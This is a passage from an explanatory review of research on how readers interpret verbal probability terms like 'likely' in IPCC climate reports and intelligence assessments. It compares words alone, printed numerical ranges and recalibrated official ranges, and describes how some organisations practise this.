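The formula can be used to check roughly whether misreading explains why the 2012 survey's means were so close to 50%. The averages in CAPphrase were 73% for "likely" and 19% for "unlikely", compared with 54% and 44% in the survey. For misreading alone to produce that difference, about 40% of readers would have to reverse each term, which is implausibly many. But people who answer 50% because they have no idea, or who place the slider carelessly, also pull the mean toward the middle. CAPphrase respondents were also highly educated, so the two groups may differ in more than their error rates. Averaging probably accounts for some of the regression in 2012, but we can't tell how much from the means alone.

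The 2009 study also reports medians. In both groups whose text had no numbers, the mean for "very likely" was about 81%, 5 points below the median, so using the mean makes the shortfall look about twice as large. For "very unlikely", the mean and the median were both about 33%, but this doesn't rule out an effect of averaging, because Budescu and colleagues averaged each person's answers to the three sentences before they took the median. Someone who answered 5%, 5% and 90% would count as a reader who thinks "very unlikely" means 33%.

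Smithson plotted the answers to the six sentences and found that the medians for "very likely" and the reversed "very unlikely" were fairly similar. The means differed because the answers for the negative term were more spread out. This suggests that scattered or mistaken answers explain a good part of the result for "very unlikely", and that the typical answer to a single sentence was closer to what the IPCC intended.

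### Regression relative to which table?

Whether readers' answers count as regressive depends on the official range they are compared with. Wintle and colleagues' participants, who read sentences from intelligence reports, took "likely" to mean 73% on average. The directive ICD 203 defines it as 55–80%, which has a midpoint of 67.5%, so the readers' average was further from 50% than the midpoint. The same was true of "unlikely", which they took to mean 29%, compared with a midpoint of 32.5%. Wintle and colleagues found regression toward 50% only for more extreme terms, and it was weaker than in the climate studies.

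An answer of 73% for "likely" falls within the range on both official scales. But it is 10 points closer to 50% than the midpoint of the IPCC's range (83%) and 5.5 points farther from 50% than the midpoint of the directive's (67.5%). Regression toward 50% therefore depends on which table readers' answers are compared with, and it can change direction when the table changes even if readers understand the word the same way.

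Smithson describes a 1997 survey in Juneau, Alaska, in which residents took "likely" in weather forecasts to mean 62.5% on average. They understood the word correctly by the US National Weather Service's 1984 rule for rain and snow, which put "likely" at 60% or 70%. Their answers look much closer to 50% than intended if they are judged against the 80–100% range that Smithson attributes to the service.

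## Does printing a numerical range beside the word help?

Readers of climate reports seldom open the official table, and having it available barely changed their answers. In 2009, Budescu and colleagues therefore proposed that the IPCC print a numerical range beside each verbal probability term, which is called the combined format. The official table would supply default ranges, which authors could narrow where the evidence allowed. One sentence might then say that Arctic ice "likely (66–85%)" contributed no more than 4 metres to a rise in sea level, and another that human activity is "likely (80–90%)" to have warmed the most extreme nights. Both sentences use "likely", but readers can see from the ranges that the second claim is more probable and that its probability is estimated more precisely.

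The proposal appeals partly because it suits both writers and readers. In the student survey that Wallsten and Budescu describe, most people preferred to express uncertainty in words but to receive it in numbers. These preferences depend on the situation. Dhami and Mandel's 2022 review, *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers*, cites evidence that doctors are less inclined to use words when a drug's side effect is severe. In the recent studies it covers, readers prefer either words combined with numbers or precise numbers. People receiving food safety information, for instance, prefer a single figure to a range.

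### Results for climate reports

Two of the four groups in the 2009 experiment read sentences with a numerical range printed beside the probability term. One group saw the IPCC's full ranges. The other saw narrower ranges within them, 5 percentage points wide for "very likely" and "very unlikely" and 10 for the other terms. The table compares these two groups with the two that saw no numbers in the text.

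| Term | Median, words only | Median, combined format | Hit rate, words only | Hit rate, combined format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 86% | 90% | 33% | 47% |
| Likely | 67% | 70% | 54% | 63% |
| Unlikely | 33% | 24% | 51% | 64% |
| Very unlikely | 33% | 17% | 27% | 40% |

Overall, the share of best estimates outside the official range fell from 53% to 41%. These figures appear to include "more likely than not", which was easier to get right. For the four terms in the table, the average hit rate rose from 41% to 54%.

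The median for "very unlikely" improved most, but 60% of readers still gave a best estimate above 10% even though the range printed in the sentence was below 10%. Some probably misread the double negative in one of the three sentences. Others may have given their own opinion of the claim instead of what the authors meant.

Narrowing the printed range narrowed readers' own ranges, as intended. For "very likely", their ranges spanned 11 points when they saw the narrow version and 23 points when they saw the full one. For "likely", they spanned 19 and 32 points. The hit rate was about the same in both groups (55% and 53%), so the narrower ranges conveyed more precision without making best estimates less accurate.

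Budescu and colleagues assigned the first 79 volunteers in the experiment only to the groups without numbers in the text, and later volunteers to all four groups. This was a flaw because early volunteers may have differed from later ones. But the two larger surveys that followed also found a benefit. Wintle and colleagues report that the hit rate in the 2012 survey of Americans was 30% with the combined format and about 20% in the other groups. In the 2014 survey of 24 countries, the combined format raised the hit rate from the table's 27% to 40%, and the average percentage overlap from 18.5% to 33.6%.

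According to Budescu, readers in the 2014 survey also told the terms apart better when the range was printed, and their interpretations were more similar across the 17 languages, which matters for a report that governments read in translation. Still, in both surveys, most of the readers' best estimates were outside the official range even when the sentence included it.

### A test with intelligence reports

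Wintle and colleagues found a larger benefit using the ranges from ICD 203, a US intelligence directive. They recruited 924 people, just over half of them Australian, who had signed up to hear about a larger research project. Each person read eight statements from US intelligence reports, such as a forecast that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" continue to deteriorate. The statements used "very likely", "likely", "unlikely" and "very unlikely" twice each.

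The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four formats. One group saw the numerical range in brackets after the term, a second could click on a link to the full table, a third could hover over the term to see its range in a pop-up box (a tooltip), and a control group had no guide. The average overlap between people's ranges and the official ones was 66% with brackets, 40% with the tooltip, 39% with the table and 32% with no guide. Brackets gave the best results for all four terms.

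The table and tooltip did poorly partly because many people never used them. Only 47% of the table group opened the table, and those who did opened it for an average of two sentences out of eight. In the tooltip group, 46% reported using the tooltip, for an average of 4.5 sentences. The researchers had already added an instruction pointing out the tooltip, because only 4 of 12 people in a pilot study had noticed it. Among people who used the guides, overlap was 44% for the table and 49% for the tooltip, well below the 66% for brackets. Even these people looked up only some of the terms, whereas the bracketed range appeared every time.

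The hit rate was 82% with brackets, compared with 30% for the combined format in the 2012 climate survey. Much of this difference was present even without numbers, since the control groups' hit rates were 59% and 21%. The directive's ranges are closer to ordinary usage than the IPCC's, and they don't overlap. Wintle's participants had also volunteered for research, so they may have read more carefully than a national sample. Adding brackets alone therefore probably wouldn't raise the IPCC's hit rate to 82%.

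In these experiments, a participant who sees "likely (55–80%)" and has to say what the authors mean by "likely" can copy the numbers. A higher score shows that people noticed the range and accepted it as the authors' meaning, which is necessary for good communication, but not that they would remember the numbers or make a better decision with them.

### Does the result depend on how agreement is scored?

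Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, object that Wintle's overlap score penalizes readers for being precise. For example, an answer of 60–75% for "likely" scores only 60%. They argue that an analyst who writes "likely" means only that the probability lies somewhere in the official range, so a reader who gives a narrower range inside it has made no mistake.

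They proposed scoring the share of the reader's own range that lies within the official one. If the reader's range runs from $a$ to $b$ and the official range from $A$ to $B$, and the two ranges meet, the score is

$$1 - \frac{\max(b-B,\,0) + \max(A-a,\,0)}{b-a}.$$

The reader who answers 60–75% now scores 100%. If a reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1–15% and the directive prescribes 5–20%, 10 of the 14 points in the reader's range fall inside the official range. That reader scores 71%, up from 53% on Wintle's measure.

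Mandel and Irwin rescored Wintle's data this way. They also left out answers whose minimum was above the maximum, whereas Wintle and colleagues had kept those answers and put the numbers in order. The table shows both overlap scores and Wintle's original hit rates.

| Format | Wintle's overlap | Mandel and Irwin's overlap | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range in brackets | 66% | 82% | 82% |
| Tooltip | 40% | 60% | 65% |
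| Linked table | 39% | 60% | 64% |
| No guide | 32% | 51% | 59% |

Every format scores higher on the new measure, but brackets still lead by a wide margin. The new measure also has a weakness, because a reader who thinks "likely" means 56–57% scores 100% even though the term covers a much wider range. The formats rank in the same order on both measures.

Although their results favour printing ranges in brackets, Mandel and Irwin are cautious about recommending it. A reader who sees that a country is "likely [55–80%]" to attack may think 55–80% is the analyst's estimate for this attack, when it is only the definition of "likely". The analyst's estimate might be 75–85%, which falls partly under "likely" and partly under "very likely".

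Budescu's proposal to narrow some ranges could add to this confusion. A narrowed range is an estimate for a particular event, while a default range only defines the word. If a report contains both, readers will need a way to tell them apart.

### Are the words still needed?

If readers see a numerical range, the word may be unnecessary. Mandel and Irwin tested this in a separate experiment with 1,202 people, using NATO's scale. Participants read a fictional intelligence forecast about whether half of a group of 1,000 displaced civilians would survive. Some saw only "likely" or "unlikely", some saw the word with its range, and some saw only the range. The hit rate was 40% for the word alone and 69% for the range, with or without the word, so removing the word when the range was shown made no difference to agreement.

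People who saw only words often answered 50%, and the median was close to 50% for both "likely" and "unlikely". The wording may have contributed to this, because "half" is the only quantity in a forecast such as "likely that half of these civilians will survive", and some people may have answered with it. The experiment may therefore exaggerate how poorly people interpret words alone, but this has less effect on the comparison between numbers alone and the combined format.

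Adding a word can also move readers' estimates away from the number beside it. Dhami and Mandel cite a study of cancer treatment in which patients gave higher estimates for side effects when they read a word such as "common" with the figure than when they read the figure alone. This fits the earlier finding that laypeople take "common" to mean a far higher probability than drug regulators intend. The ordinary meaning of "likely" is much closer to its official range, so adding that word should distort estimates less.

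Dhami and Mandel conclude that precise numbers are better than words when the stakes are high. People find numbers clearer and combine several probabilities more accurately with them. An organisation can also check numerical forecasts against what happened and help its forecasters improve. Dhami and Mandel are less favourable to numerical ranges. Some readers take one end of the range as the most likely value. In one study, nearly half of the participants who saw a range waited for more information before deciding, even though waiting was costly and they also had a best estimate.

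People who are bad with numbers also have more trouble with official scales, which counts against the common objection that they need words. Wintle and colleagues found a moderate correlation (0.25) between numerical skill and overlap with the official ranges, and Dhami and Mandel cite other studies in which more numerate people distinguished the words better.

The better reasons to keep the words are that writers find them easier to use and that scientists who disagree about the exact probability can often agree on a term. Dhami and Mandel themselves accept that a precise figure may misrepresent what experts know when a problem involves many uncertainties. But a range without a word would address that concern, and readers in the NATO experiment understood it just as well.

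The evidence on credibility is mixed. In studies that Dhami and Mandel review, people initially found forecasters who used words about as credible as those who used numbers. When a low-probability event did not occur, forecasters seemed more credible if they had used a negative term than if they had used a number. When the event did occur, forecasters who had called it "unlikely" lost more credibility than those who had said 20%. Forecasters who gave both also lost more credibility when the word came first ("unlikely, 20%") than when the number did. If an organisation uses both, it may be better to put the number first.

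### How numbers affect decisions

Intelligence officials have long worried that numbers make guesswork look scientific and so encourage decision makers to take risks. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser tested this in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* with 407 national security professionals, most of them US military officers. The participants read about proposed actions, such as a hostage rescue, and rated their support on a seven-point scale. Some read the probabilities in words and others in numbers.

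Numbers did not make participants more willing to act. In one sample of 199 people, average support for the rescue fell from 5.3 with words to 4.5 with numbers, while support for waiting for more information rose from 3.1 to 4.1. In the other sample of 208, which considered three different actions, support fell by only 0.1 overall, which was not statistically significant.

The choice of number, rather than the use of numbers, may explain the caution in the first sample. Friedman and colleagues replaced "likely" with 65%, but Wintle's participants took "likely" to mean 73% on average. If the security professionals understood the word the same way, those who saw the number were judging a rescue with a lower chance of success. The experiment still does not support the fear that numbers encourage recklessness.

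People tend to be too certain when they estimate probabilities themselves, and using numbers made this worse among the professionals, especially those whose estimates were poor to begin with. Friedman and colleagues think training could correct this. An analyst who has to choose from a few broad terms can't express as much false precision, which is a reason to let writers choose a term even if readers also see its range. But the study only compared words with numbers, so it provides no direct evidence about using both together.

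### Changing the official ranges instead

Organisations could also keep the text as it is and change the official ranges to match ordinary usage. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues derived such ranges from the everyday meanings that more than 300 Americans gave in the 2014 climate survey. They drew a membership function for each person and term, averaged the functions for each term, and put the boundary between neighbouring terms where the average curves crossed. They also tried a simpler method that used only people's best estimates.

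| Term | IPCC range | New range from membership functions | New range from best estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 90–100% | 75–100% | 65–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 40–75% | 45–65% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 15–40% | 15–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 0–15% | 0–15% |

Ho and colleagues then checked how many British and Australian best estimates for the IPCC sentences fell within each set of ranges. About 26% fell within the IPCC's ranges and between 40% and 50% within the new ones, depending on the method and the country. Budescu puts the figure for the new ranges at around 40%. The improvement is about as large as the gain from the combined format in the same survey.

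Most of the improvement comes from placing the ranges where people's answers already were. Answers are more likely to fall inside a wider range, but width explains little of the gain because the new ranges average 25 percentage points and the IPCC's average 22.

The new ranges have drawbacks, though. "Likely" would include events with a probability of 40%, which probably won't happen. The study had no term for an even chance, so "likely" and "unlikely" had to meet near the middle. "Very likely" would cover everything from 75% up, and an author who was 97% sure would need another term or a printed number to say so. Readers would also have to remember that "very likely" could mean a lower probability in a new report than in an old one.

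Ho and colleagues used the same approach with intelligence analysts, deriving ranges from 34 Canadians and testing them on 27 Britons. The ranges from membership functions had a hit rate of 79%, compared with 58% for the simpler method, 56% for the British scale and 53% for the US scale. These percentages are rough because there were so few analysts.

In a 2016 paper for an IPCC expert meeting in Oslo, Budescu recommended both changing the ranges and printing them beside the term every time. The new ranges would match ordinary usage and not overlap. For example, he suggested a default of 60–85% for "likely", which authors could narrow to 65–75% if the data justified it. This would avoid the awkward 40% boundary.

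### What organisations do

Organisations disagree about whether to print numbers beside probability words. According to Dhami and Mandel, the European Medicines Agency recommends putting a frequency next to a word such as "common" when describing side effects. Friedman and colleagues quote a 2015 memorandum in which the US Defense Intelligence Agency says it "does not condone the use of probability percentages" to express likelihood in its products. That same year, ICD 203 assigned a percentage range to each term.

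The European Food Safety Authority has separate guidance for different audiences. In *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, Hart, Maxim and colleagues (2019) cover eight ways an assessment may express uncertainty, including precise and approximate probabilities. They acknowledge that evidence on how best to communicate these was limited, and that some of their advice rests on judgement.

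A Canadian intelligence unit put numbers in its reports from 2004 to 2011, writing, for example, that it was "very unlikely (1/10)" that either of two countries would decide to start a war in the next six months. Wintle and colleagues recount that members of the unit resisted the numbers at first, particularly percentages, because they feared readers would think someone had calculated them scientifically. They got used to the numbers over time, and Barnes, who ran the trial, reported that people paid more attention to the analysts' judgements of probability.
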